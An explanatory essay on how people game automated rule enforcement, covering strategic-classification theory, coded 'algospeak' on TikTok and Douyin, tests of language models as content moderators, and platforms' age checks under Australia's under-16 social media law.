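# How people game automated rule enforcement, and what AI enforcers can learn from it

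## Rules applied by machines and how people respond to them

An automated enforcer is a system that applies a rule to people's conduct with little or no human judgment in each case. Examples include speed cameras that issue fines and software that public offices use to assign building permits or decide who qualifies for a benefit. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) describes this use of software by public offices as increasingly common. Often someone other than the state runs the system. The law may require an intermediary, such as a bank, online platform or other firm, to enforce a rule on its own users.

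People and firms governed by a rule find out what the system measures and adjust to it. Some change their conduct, while others game the rule by changing only the measurement. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An enforcer that expects gaming can tighten the rule, but a tighter rule tends to burden people who did nothing wrong as well as those who gamed it.

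### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish bright-line rules, which depend on a fixed fact, from standards, which call for judgment. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) gives a speed limit of fifty miles an hour as an example of a rule, and a duty to drive at a speed reasonable under the circumstances as an example of a standard. Under the standard, somebody has to decide afterwards what speed was reasonable.

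Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares rules and standards by their costs. A rule typically costs more to create, because lawmakers must work out its content in advance. A standard costs more to use, because each person must work out what it requires before acting and an adjudicator must do so again later. This favours rules for situations that arise often. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply find out what it requires. That knowledge also helps people who want to go as close to the limit as they can without breaking the rule.

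Standards also have weaknesses. Whether a firm has taken "reasonable steps" depends partly on what the steps cost, and the firm knows its costs better than the regulator does, so it can claim that doing more would be unreasonable. In favor of standards, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a rule's clarity becomes a liability when technology changes faster than legislators can rewrite the rule.

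For most of their history, machines could apply only rules. According to Citron, this is because software fixes the outcome for a given set of facts before any case arises, so an agency that automates a policy has chosen to govern by rules. Citron concluded that agencies should not automate decisions that need a standard, such as whether to accept an excuse that no programmer foresaw, and warned that the convenience of code would push agencies towards oversimplified policy. Code had already departed from the law in Colorado's public benefits system, where programmers altered more than nine hundred rules while encoding them. The system required caseworkers to record whether a person on food stamps was a "beggar", although neither federal nor state policy called for this.

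Governments have begun to write law as code. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recounts that Sergot and Kowalski expressed the British Nationality Act as a logic program in 1986, which showed that code could handle general rules with layers of exceptions. New Zealand was the first government to try it, in 2018, with a programme called Better Rules. Denmark decided the same year that its new laws must be "digital-ready", and the French tax administration writes parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language that sets each line of code beside the statutory text it implements. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* argues that code removes the ambiguity and flexibility of legal language, and that most efforts to rewrite law as software will fail, as earlier attempts to turn every standard into a rule did.

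An AI enforcer is an automated enforcer that uses a learned model to interpret the rule or the conduct. With a language model, it can now in principle consider a rule's purpose (what its makers wanted to achieve) as well as its letter (what its words or code test). *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that language models' judgments of rule violations track both.

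### What a machine measures in place of the conduct

Even a clear rule can change when it is automated. In baseball, a pitch at which the batter does not swing counts as a strike if it passes through the strike zone, a space above home plate, and otherwise as a ball. The rulebook sets the top of the zone midway between the batter's shoulders and the top of the uniform trousers, and the bottom just below the kneecap, both measured when the batter stands ready to swing. Although this definition seems to leave little to interpretation, *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American major leagues needed seven years of experiments to automate it.

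The league's automated strike zone runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height. The league had tried to base the zone on the batter's stance, as the rulebook requires, but its tracking system had no measurement point between the hip joint and the shoulder. The league also replaced the rulebook's three-dimensional zone with a flat plane at the middle of the plate. Under the rulebook, a curveball that clips any part of the three-dimensional zone is a strike, but umpires had rarely called such pitches strikes, and players complained when the machine did. The automated zone is therefore partly a technical workaround and partly a reflection of how people had applied the rule before. The league uses the machine only when a team challenges a human umpire's call. In a 2024 league survey, 8% of players and coaches wanted it to make every call.

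Standing height is a proxy here, meaning a measurable feature that stands in for what the rule is about. Nearly every automated rule relies on a proxy, which can flag harmless cases and miss harmful ones. Speed, for example, is a proxy for dangerous driving. If the limit is fifty, a driver doing fifty-five on a dry, empty road breaks it without endangering anyone, while a driver doing forty-five in thick fog obeys it and may kill someone. Raising the limit spares more harmless drivers but lets through more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. No limit avoids both errors, because speed and danger only tend to go together. A false positive is a case the enforcer flags although nobody did anything wrong, and a proxy will produce some even if the camera works perfectly.

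### Compliance, avoidance, evasion, displacement

Suppose a city tries to reduce air pollution by charging diesel vans above a certain weight to enter the centre, and enforces the charge with cameras that read number plates. A delivery firm can comply by buying an electric van. It can avoid the charge lawfully by buying a new diesel van slightly under the weight limit. If many firms do this, the vehicle register will show bunching, an unusual number of vans just under the limit. The firm can also evade the charge unlawfully by using a false plate, or it can keep the old van and drive it on streets just outside the zone. This last response is called displacement, because the conduct moves to where the enforcer does not look.

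These four responses differ greatly in their legality and their effect on air quality, but in each case the cameras record one fewer heavy diesel van. A city that judged the scheme by its own enforcement data would therefore count all four as successes.

Displacement also occurs among people with nothing to hide. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) takes an example from Virginia Eubanks's work on child welfare, in which a risk-scoring tool counts a family's past use of public services, including food stamps and public housing. Eubanks argues that this gives families a reason to avoid such help for fear of a high score. A family that does so still has the same need, but the need no longer appears in the record.

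### The strategic classification model

*Strategic Classification*, by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), sets out a model that computer scientists use to study these responses. Its opening example is school admissions. Studies have found that the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so counting them could make an admissions algorithm more accurate. But books are cheap, and parents who know about the rule can raise their count by buying books that nobody will read.

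The model is a game with two players, "Jury" and "Contestant". Jury moves first and publishes a classifier f, a function that accepts or rejects each person on the basis of measured features x. Contestant sees f and may change x into something else, x′, at a cost c(x, x′). A person therefore picks the x′ that maximises

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the value to that person of the decision that x′ brings. Anyone whom Jury already accepts stays put. Anyone else looks for the cheapest x′ that would pass, and moves there if passing is worth the price. Jury wants its decisions to match what people deserved on their *original* features, and it chooses f knowing how they will respond.

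Take a test on which people who truly score 60 or more deserve to pass. Passing is worth 10 to everyone, and each faked point costs 1. If Jury sets the cutoff at 60, a person with a true score of 55 can buy five points for 5, gain 10 and come out ahead. Someone at 49 would have to pay 11 for something worth 10, and does not bother. Everyone from 50 up passes. (The person at exactly 50 gains nothing by moving. Hardt and colleagues assume that such a person stays put; the example follows the other common convention, that the person moves.)

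Jury can anticipate this. Because nobody will fake more than ten points, it raises the cutoff by ten, to 70. A person at 59 would now need to fake eleven points and doesn't try, while everyone at 60 or above can still reach the cutoff. This restores the intended split, and Jury's accuracy is perfect by the model's own measure.

Hardt and colleagues proved that this kind of reply works for more than a single test score. For a broad class of cost functions they call separable, an efficient algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best accuracy any published classifier could reach. For cost functions in general, even approximating that accuracy is computationally intractable (NP-hard). They also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using costs that roughly represented the revenue a spammer loses by altering a message. The method beat a standard classifier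 even when spammers gamed only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong.

Hardt and colleagues doubt that keeping the classifier f secret is a robust defence against gaming, because classifiers leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. Real enforcers still have to decide whether to publish their rules. Italy, for example, has published revenue thresholds for tax audits. Field experiments in Kenya and Chile have tested enforcement designed on the assumption that people will try to game it.

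### The burden on honest people

A person whose true score is 65 deserves to pass, and under the old cutoff passed without doing anything. With the cutoff at 70, that person has to fake five points to pass. Someone at 60 has to fake ten, which is exactly as much trouble as passing is worth. Deserving people below 70 fail if they refuse to fake points or do not know that everyone else does. Jury's accuracy is perfect only on the assumption that they fake points too.

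Enforcement overreaches when it burdens or punishes people whose conduct does not go against the rule's purpose. In the simplest form of overreach, the burden comes from a sensible correction for other people's gaming, and nobody has made a mistake or acted in bad faith.

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) formally defined a classifier's social burden as the least that a person who deserves acceptance would have to spend to be accepted, averaged over all such people. They proved that when people respond strategically, any gain in accuracy over the cutoff that would be best if nobody gamed raises this burden. The example works out as follows, with one person at each whole score.

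| Cutoff | Lowest true score that passes | Undeserving people who pass | Total cost for deserving people to reach the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 65 | 55 | 5 | 15 |
| 70 | 60 | 0 | 55 |
| 75 | 65 | 0 | 120 |

A cutoff of 75 is worse than 70, since it stops no more cheats and makes the five people from 60 to 64 give up. Choosing a cutoff between 60 and 70 means trading undeserved passes against the burden on applicants. A cutoff of 65 removes half of the undeserved passes and adds little more than a quarter of the burden. Milli and colleagues point out that earlier work had concentrated on the two ends of that range, and they argue that the best cutoff is usually somewhere between. Their example is an aid agency after a disaster, when the people who deserve help may be least able to prove it and every false claim uses up supplies.

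The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose faking a point is twice as hard for some people, perhaps because they have less money or know less about how the test works, so they can fake only five points while others can fake ten. With the cutoff at 60, this harmed no one who deserved to pass. A cutoff of 70 shuts out those among them who truly score 60 to 64, while people with the same true scores who can fake more easily get through. Milli and colleagues proved more generally that raising the cutoff never narrows the gap between two such groups and usually widens it.

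Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so they needed more points on average to reach a given cutoff. When the researchers assumed a fixed cost for each added point, the difference in burden between the two groups grew as the lender's threshold rose. Because the scores are real but the cost is assumed, the exercise shows the direction of the effect but little about its size. The gaming itself does occur, since creditworthy Americans open credit lines to improve their scores.

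### When adjusting to a rule is an improvement

Every added point in the example was fake, but people also respond to tests by studying. Gaming changes only the measured feature, whereas improvement also changes the quality that the feature is meant to measure. The parents' unread books are gaming, but an enforcer that treated all adjustment as gaming would also try to stop the child who read more.

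Kleinberg and Raghavan asked when an evaluator can steer people towards the intended kind of effort. In their classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework. An hour spent cheating on the test adds 3 to the test mark, an hour spent copying homework adds 3 to the homework mark, and an hour of study adds 2 to each. Cheating raises either mark more than study does, but if the two marks count equally, an hour of study adds 2 to the final grade and an hour of cheating adds 1.5. If every hour adds the same amount, study earns a higher grade than cheating as long as each piece of work counts for less than two thirds of the grade.

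The teacher can choose weights that make students study only if cheating takes more effort than studying for the same marks. In this example, matching one hour of study takes a cheat two thirds of an hour on the test and two thirds on the homework, which is more than an hour in total. If study added only 1 to each mark, the cheat would need forty minutes in total, and no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could make students study. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this comparison determines in general whether such a scheme can induce the wanted effort, and that whenever one can, a weighted sum can too. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), which studies repeated promotion and relegation between levels, adopts a similar condition from earlier work: some way of improving must achieve more for the same effort than every way of gaming. This suggests that an enforcer could measure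 several things that honest conduct improves together but that a cheat would have to fake one by one.

The possibility of real improvement complicates the case against high cutoffs. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can either manipulate their score or put in more effort to improve, which is more likely to raise the score enough to pass. In this model, a firm that anticipates gaming sets a stricter threshold, which moves unqualified people from cheating to real improvement. Milli and colleagues hold each person's true merit fixed, so in their model the extra effort is entirely wasted. Whether a cutoff should be raised therefore depends largely on whether the people below it can become qualified. Students often can, while a person whose name resembles one on a blacklist cannot.

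Even in the hopeful version, some honest people lose out. Under the firm's best threshold, qualified people whose scores happen to be too low can still manipulate them, and they are in the same position as the person with a true 65. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh found another problem. When a firm imposes equal treatment of groups, such as equal acceptance rates, without anticipating how people will respond, the constraint can weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. A firm that anticipated the responses could meet the same constraint and keep the incentive.

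All of this assumes that someone can tell improvement from gaming. Much of the literature assumes a list of features that count as real causes of merit, but *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) objects that the knowledge needed to make such a list is often missing. In its model, no list exists beforehand, and whether a change counts as manipulation depends partly on the classifier in use. An enforcer may therefore have to redo its catalogue of suspicious behaviour whenever the rule changes.

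## Coded words on social media platforms

Large platforms receive more posts than people could read, so software makes the first decision about most of them. It also enforces rules about users, such as age limits. On TikTok, software checks every upload and human moderators review what it flags. The simplest filter is a word list, and the platform blocks any caption or search term that matches an entry. A classifier learns from labelled examples to score each text, for example on how likely it is to attack somebody's identity, and the platform acts on scores above a cutoff. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) describes a shift from both kinds of filter towards language models, which read a policy written in ordinary prose and apply it to the post.

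A platform can delete a post, suspend the account, or leave the post up and show it to fewer people. Platforms often do the last of these without telling the user, and users who suspect it call it shadowbanning. Someone whose video gets few views cannot tell whether the platform showed it to fewer people or people just didn't like it.

All these filters work from the words in a post, which are only a proxy for its meaning. "Suicide" occurs both in posts that encourage it and in posts that try to prevent it. Users who expect a word to trigger a filter respell it ("seggs" for "sex") or replace it with another word ("unalive" for "kill") or an emoji, a practice called algospeak. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) point out in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* that this reverses ordinary secret writing, since the writer wants any human reader to understand the message and only the machine to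 miss it.

Algospeak is gaming in the sense used so far, because it changes what the filter measures without changing the message. But the platform's rules may allow the message, in which case the user is like the test-taker with a true score of 65 who has to fake five points to clear a raised cutoff.

### Creators who avoided permitted words

In June 2022, Klug, Steen and Yurechko compiled 70 coded terms from news stories and social media posts, searched for them on TikTok, and wrote to 198 people whose videos used them. Nineteen agreed to an interview. Most were in the United States, and each had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (2023) reports that most of the 19 had already received at least one formal notice of a violation, for things like harassment, dangerous acts or nudity. TikTok had removed their videos, stopped them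 from uploading for a time or, in a few cases, banned their accounts. Some also believed that TikTok had shadowbanned them.

Few of these creators discussed anything that TikTok's published guidelines forbid. They made videos about sex education, books, pole dancing, autism and gay life. One who taught about sexual assault told the interviewers that TikTok had removed a video for harassment because it contained the word "harassment", and that the video stayed up once the creator partly masked the word. A book reviewer used an emoji for fictional murders. Another creator had seen TikTok remove some videos that mentioned colours in contexts unrelated to race, and concluded that even "my favorite color is white" would need a coded spelling.

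The creators started by disguising single words in captions and hashtags, which they thought the software checked first. Several noticed that the software began to detect the disguised words. A sex educator expected it to recognize "seggs" eventually, and others said that swapping letters for numbers no longer helped. They moved on to emoji, invented words and gestures, and one began whispering. Some added the words "fake body" to videos of people in light clothing, believing this would stop the software from classifying the videos as nudity.

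All this took time away from the videos. One creator complained of spending more effort trying to "dodge this little community guidelines bot" than making something useful, and several said they would rather not write this way. A few found that their audiences enjoyed the coded words as jokes. Klug and colleagues conclude that algospeak protected the creators from penalties but made it harder for them to produce good and authentic videos.

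The interviews are good evidence of what such people feared and did, but much weaker evidence of how often TikTok wrongly removes videos. When looking for people to interview, the researchers left out videos with graphic nudity, violence or extremism, which partly explains why the speakers in their sample were mostly harmless. The account of each removal also comes from the person whose video TikTok removed.

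### Rules that may not exist

Some of the 19 participants doubted the filter they were trying to avoid. A few told Klug and colleagues that creators may blame shadowbanning when a video just gets fewer views than they had hoped, and one called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

*Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) examined the same question with far more data, using 200,913 Chinese "movie-recap" videos from 96 YouTube channels, in which a narrator retells the plot of a film. At least 73 of the channels also post on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, where they usually have much larger audiences. When a caption alters a word, the narrator still says the original, so it can be recovered from the audio.

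Zhao extracted the captions from the video frames with image-recognition software, then used GPT-4o, a language model, to identify possible altered terms and their original forms. Zhao checked these by hand and kept those that could be confirmed, producing a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. The dictionary covers only words in which Latin letters replace some or all of the Chinese characters. It leaves out emoji, substitute words and omissions, so the counts are a minimum.

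Even so, about 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained altered terms. In 9% of videos, more than a tenth of the dictionary's words appeared in altered form. Many of the words concerned killing, drugs or weapons, as one would expect from people retelling thrillers. Others were ordinary words such as "first" and "most". China's advertising law forbids such absolute claims about products, and platforms enforce the ban on merchants, but the narrators were following it when describing film plots.

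Creators run their text through two commercial tools, Cizhua and Check51, before posting to see which words might get them into trouble. To find out what creators might be afraid of, Zhao restored the original wording in a random 5% of the caption text and ran it through both tools. At least one tool flagged the original wording for 61 of the 171 altered terms in the sample (36%). The tools also raised thousands of flags on words that creators had left alone.

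The 110 can't be taken as the share of evasion aimed at imaginary rules, because the tools are not Douyin's filter. Their makers have a reason to exaggerate the danger, and the tools may still miss words that Douyin does restrict. Zhao treats them as a rough guide to what creators believe. The low overlap does show that creators and the companies that advise them have quite different lists in mind, so at least one of those lists must be a poor match for Douyin's real one.

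Douyin's statements suggest that creators are working around imagined rules. A vice president of the company said that the word restrictions apply to e-commerce and not to ordinary users, and that the supposed need for a code word for "money" was a rumour Douyin had already debunked. Douyin also claims that it can recognise sensitive words in altered form, which would make altering them ineffective. Zhao attributes creators' continued use of altered words to a lack of trust. In this account, they have seen others penalised, or their own view counts fall for no visible reason, and they give this more weight than an official denial.

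A narrator who says "kill" aloud over a caption that disguises it must be assuming that the platform checks text but not speech, or is at least less strict about speech. Some of the TikTok creators assumed the opposite, which is why one whispered. Neither group knows which assumption is right. Finding out would require pairs of videos that differ only in the altered word, and a comparison of how many people the platform showed each version to. Zhao's data does not allow that comparison, and since the videos came from YouTube, it is not even certain which platform's filter the creators had in mind. Much of the evasion is probably aimed at rules that do not apply to the people evading them, but nobody outside the platforms can say how much.

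In Hardt and colleagues' model of strategic classification, people see the published rule, and anyone it already accepts does not change. On social media, people have to guess at the rule, and many go to the trouble of disguising words it would have accepted. Secrecy therefore does harm that the model leaves out, besides being a weak defence. The less people know about a filter, the more harmless speech they will disguise or give up. Data like Zhao's cannot show what people gave up saying. The dictionary contains hardly any disguised names of political leaders and little on gay or transgender subjects, and Zhao suspects that creators avoid those topics altogether.

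Guesses about one platform's rules also affect what people post on others. Creators who post one video on several platforms tend to write for the strictest, so overseas viewers on YouTube read captions shaped by what someone in China believes about Douyin. Zhao argues that the habit of disguising words reinforces itself, because users who see a disguised word conclude that the plain one is dangerous. Platforms could weaken the habit by telling people when they have cut a video's reach and why. Creators would then rely less on rumour, though the same information would also help people selling drugs.

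### Instagram's banned tags

The film narrators were harmless, but an older case involves speech that a platform had good reason to restrict. In the early 2010s, some Instagram users formed communities that promoted eating disorders as a way of life, and they found each other through hashtags. Instagram made several of these tags unsearchable and put warnings on others. In *#thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) used 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to study what happened after these restrictions.

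Users kept posting under altered spellings of the banned tags. The communities that did so became more active and posted more. According to Georgia Tech's summary of the study, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), posts under the altered tags also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider eating-disorder community.

This is displacement, and the ban appears to have made things worse, though the data do not quite prove it. People who learn a new spelling are likely to be the most committed, so the posts under it would look more extreme even if nobody had changed. The posts also cannot show how many people searched for a banned tag, found nothing and gave up. Fillies and colleagues argue for leaky filters on related grounds, because a code that is harder for a machine to detect is usually harder for newcomers to understand, so a harmful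 group forced into obscure language loses part of its audience. On Instagram, the ban may have both reduced the number of people who found the communities by accident and made the environment worse for those already inside. The second effect is hard to excuse in a ban meant to protect people with an eating disorder.

Chancellor proposed leaving the tags searchable but showing links to help organisations to anyone who selected one. Instagram could also have suggested recovery-related terms in the search box in place of similar tags. Someone who searches for such a tag may need help, and blocking the search misses the chance to offer it. By 2022 TikTok was doing part of this. When the TikTok interviewers searched for their 70 terms, three returned no videos, only a reminder of the guidelines or the number of a crisis line. Two of the three were coded phrases for suicide.

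### What language models recognise

Word lists miss respelled words until somebody adds each new form. A language model can in principle work out an unfamiliar form from context, and several teams tested this in 2026. For *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 recent posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Two trained annotators decided whether each post contained coded language and marked the exact words. They agreed closely and found coded language in 45% of the posts. This share is high because the researchers had sought out posts likely to contain it.

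Three models then did the same job, first with only a general instruction and a few examples, and then with a guide to eleven ways people disguise meaning, such as respelling, sound-alikes, ciphers and emoji.

| Model | Posts judged correctly, without and with the guide | Coded expressions found, without and with | Marked expressions that were really coded, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5%, 84.3% | 48%, 62% | 79%, 71% |
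| Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2%, 83.2% | 62%, 66% | 75%, 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8%, 82.8% | 53%, 59% | 68%, 71% |

The models clearly improve on older statistical methods, which got at most 68% of posts right, but they are still far from reliable. Even with the guide, each model missed at least a third of the coded expressions, and more than a quarter of what it marked was not coded. The guide helped GPT-5.4 detect much more coded language but noticeably increased its false positives. On 800 Chinese reviews, about half of them coded, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 scored 58% and 55% without the guide, little better than chance, and 70% and 63% with it. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), which also tested models on Chinese reviews, found a similar tradeoff among older models, where the one that caught the most coded language was also less precise.

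How well a coded word works depends greatly on the kind of disguise. Fillies and colleagues altered twenty false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways and to five degrees, and asked seven models whether each contained misinformation. The models usually detected it despite familiar respellings. Substitute words prevented detection at much lower degrees of alteration, but also made the original meaning hard to recover. The test was small and artificial, and it used models instead of human readers to judge comprehension. Still, the results fit the TikTok creators' reports that respellings stop working sooner than invented words.

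Moderators have to decide whether a coded message does any harm as well as recognise the code, and the results for judging harm are much worse. One queer creator interviewed about TikTok said that the app always removed videos in which they wrote an anti-gay slur in a friendly or proud way. Linguists call this reclaimed use. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which classifiers and language models wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs in posts by gay and transgender people.

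Chance and Chang tested four general language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the targeted communities had labelled each post's use of the slur as reclaimed or derogatory. The researchers measured each system's agreement with the annotators' majority label on a scale where 0 is equivalent to random guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. Across the three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. Labelling every post as reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation tool did better than that, and only after the researchers added definitions of both uses to the prompt. Nearly every system did worst on the slur reclaimed within Black communities.

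WildGuard, a moderation model from the research institute AllenAI, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, along with nearly all the derogatory ones. AllenAI designed it mainly to check conversations between people and chatbots, so this was not quite a fair test. Google's ShieldGemma is more instructive because its policy can be edited. When the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 13 percentage points for reclaimed posts and 6 for derogatory ones. It wrongly flagged fewer harmless posts but became more likely to miss real abuse. This is close to the effect of raising the cutoff for flagging a post, and Chance and Chang conclude that the model had not become better at distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory uses.

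These systems are well behind the best models of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Better models won't remove all of the difficulty, though. The people who labelled the posts were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group in question, but a filter looking at a single post usually can't tell who wrote it. To supply that information, a platform would have to keep records of its users' race and sexuality.

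### Failing filters or suppressed speech

Algospeak can be read as a sign that filters are failing, because people say forbidden things in new words and the software misses them. It can also be read as a way around filters that unjustly block legitimate speech. Both readings can be true of the same filter, since one that tests words will miss harmful messages in unfamiliar words and catch harmless ones in familiar words. But the two readings suggest different remedies. If the filters are failing, they should learn the codes faster, but a filter that learns only what "seggs" means will go back to removing the sex educator's videos.

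Which remedy does more good depends on how much coded speech breaks a rule. The studies cannot settle this, because most of them selected their material in ways that favoured one answer. Chancellor and colleagues picked a community that promoted something dangerous, while the TikTok interviewers left out the most graphic and extreme videos. Firoozfar and colleagues had their annotators record whether a post was coded, but not whether it was harmful. Zhao's sample comes closest to ordinary use, at least for one popular genre, and consists largely of people describing films. That favours the second reading for most algospeak by volume. The first reading has its best support in the Instagram case, where the possible harm was far greater, but that evidence is more than ten years old and concerns a crude ban on search terms.

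For an AI enforcer, a disguised word is poor evidence of bad intent. Finding "unalive" in a caption mainly shows that the writer is worried about moderation. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore advise against using their detector to remove posts automatically. They would use it to pick out posts and work out what the words mean, then have a separate model or a person judge the intent, the target and the likely harm. The evidence on reclaimed slurs suggests that machines are worse at making those judgments than at decoding the words, so a platform that uses only the detector will probably silence more people who have done nothing wrong.

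## Age checks under Australia's under-16 social media law

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, considers that the law covers ten services: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The Department of Infrastructure's *Social media minimum age* explains that the platforms are responsible for complying, and that children and their parents face no penalty.

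The law combines a bright-line rule, the minimum age of 16, with a standard, that platforms take reasonable steps to enforce it. A court may have to judge whether a platform's steps were reasonable, and a platform does not break the law merely because some children still have accounts. To win a penalty, eSafety must show which steps the platform could have taken, how well they work, what they cost and which ones the platform took. The law covers only accounts, so a child may still watch videos on several of these services without logging in.

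### How platforms check age

The simplest check is to ask for a date of birth. It fails when a child has lied, sometimes years earlier. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report on the law's first three months, gives the example of a child who signed up at 12 claiming to be 14. Two years later, the child is 14 but the account's declared age is 16. In its guidance, eSafety therefore tells platforms not to rely on declared age alone.

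Platforms can also infer age from behaviour. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses AI to search posts, comments, bios and captions for clues such as birthday celebrations and school grades (Meta, 2026). The software has little evidence to use if a child rarely posts, and it may mistake an adult who posts about school for a child. eSafety found that some platforms' models seemed to need months to flag an account with confidence, and that other platforms had not used inference for this law.

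In face estimation, a model guesses the user's age from an image. A government-sponsored trial found this effective for people well above or below an age limit, but its error rate is higher near 16, so it will pass some 15-year-olds and reject some 16-year-olds. Checking an identity document or bank record is more reliable, provided the record belongs to the person who presents it. However, users have to reveal more about themselves, and people without documents cannot use this method.

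eSafety recommends combining these methods in what it calls a waterfall. A platform starts with light checks and demands a stronger one, such as a document, only from users it has reason to doubt. Some platforms instead let users repeat the check they had failed. eSafety found that some allowed ten or more attempts, although recommended practice is no more than five. Others offered a second face scan to children who had already passed one and had since come under suspicion.

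As a hypothetical example, suppose a face scan wrongly passes a 15-year-old three times in ten, and each result is independent of the last. A child with five attempts gets through 83% of the time, and a child with ten attempts 97%. A child who instead has to pass two different checks with the same error rate gets through 9% of the time. Real scans of one face are not independent, because a child who looks old will look old each time, so retries help less than this. Requiring both checks would also turn away about half of real 16-year-olds if each check wrongly rejected them three times in ten.

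### Fewer accounts, nearly as much use

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) is the first evaluation of the law. In November and December 2025, eSafety surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, along with one parent of each. In March and April 2026 it surveyed 1,021 of the same children again. The results below cover the 803 who were still under 16.

| Service | Had an account, before and after | Used in the past four weeks, before and after |
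|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2%, 23.3% | 78.0%, 73.6% |
| Snapchat | 28.6%, 23.3% | 31.5%, 27.9% |
| TikTok | 28.2%, 21.7% | 35.8%, 34.6% |
| Instagram | 21.6%, 19.3% | 26.4%, 25.5% |
| Facebook | 12.4%, 11.2% | 17.3%, 17.2% |
| Any of the ten | 52.4%, 42.1% | 85.9%, 81.5% |

The share of children with an account fell by about ten percentage points, but use fell by only four. About 13% of the children had an account before the law but not after, and most of these still used a restricted service without one. Around three in five children used social media daily both before and after the law.

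The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the law's effect from other changes. Children this age tend to get accounts as they grow older, so the law may have prevented more accounts than the fall suggests. But some children may have hidden their accounts from a government survey.

An earlier survey of 898 parents, eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions* (2026), had found a larger fall, from 49.7% to 31.3% of children aged 8 to 15. But those parents had to recall the earlier situation, and eSafety warns that they may not have known about every account. Other studies also found that most children were still using social media. The South China Morning Post's *Australia PM* (2026) cites a British study that found 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds were still using it three months after the law took effect. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports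 that a survey by the data company Pureprofile found the same of 78% of under-16s.

### Platforms that did not ask

eSafety asked the 357 children who still had accounts how they had kept them, and let them choose more than one answer. Half (50.2%) said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Another common answer was that the account listed an age of 16 or over (37.1%), and 18.2% said that a check had got their age wrong. Fewer had used make-up, someone else's ID or a similar trick (12%), had help from a parent (10.9%), opened a new account after losing one (8.5%) or used a VPN, which hides a user's location (7.4%).

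iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* reports that the government has compared the law to minimum drinking ages. But about half of the children who kept accounts did so on a platform that never asked them to prove their age. Pureprofile similarly found that only 31% of children had ever had a face scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16.

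"Not asked" may mean that a platform ignored an age it already knew. One parent told eSafety that a daughter's accounts stayed open even though she had signed up with her real date of birth. "Not asked" can also mean that the child had claimed to be older and the platform had not yet detected the false age. eSafety did not ask the parents in its earlier survey whether their children had given their true ages, and it acknowledges that finding false ones takes time.

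*Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a July 2026 test of sign-up. The team behind the government's earlier trial opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten platforms, giving the holder's age as 16, and no platform asked for proof. A platform could reply that it would have caught a real child later, because a new account has no history for software to study. The children's answers suggest that platforms often had not caught them after three months.

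eSafety's March report describes other ways in which platforms made it easy to stay. At least one invited users who had already declared themselves under 16 to take an age check in case they had entered the wrong age. Some blocked a child who gave an under-16 birth date for only a few hours, after which the child could try an older one. Some would not act on a parent's report without proof of parenthood, such as a lawyer's letter, even where they asked for less proof from a person vouching that a child was 16 or over.

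The platform that sent the invitations said it wanted to avoid locking out people who had made an honest mistake. That is a legitimate aim, but eSafety argues that platforms offering face scans to self-declared 14- and 15-year-olds must have known many would wrongly pass. Communications minister Anika Wells said platforms that allowed endless scans were upholding neither the law's purpose nor "the actual law", Shepparton News reported. No court has yet decided whether allowing endless scans breaks the law.

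Hardt and colleagues' model of strategic classification assumes that whoever sets the test wants it to give the right answer. A social media company has less reason to want this, because it loses a user whenever it correctly identifies a 15-year-old. (A bank that screens payments for sanctions has more reason to be too strict.) Much of what looked like children evading the law was therefore companies doing little to enforce it. Companies can also game a standard themselves by adding a check they know is weak and citing it as a reasonable step.

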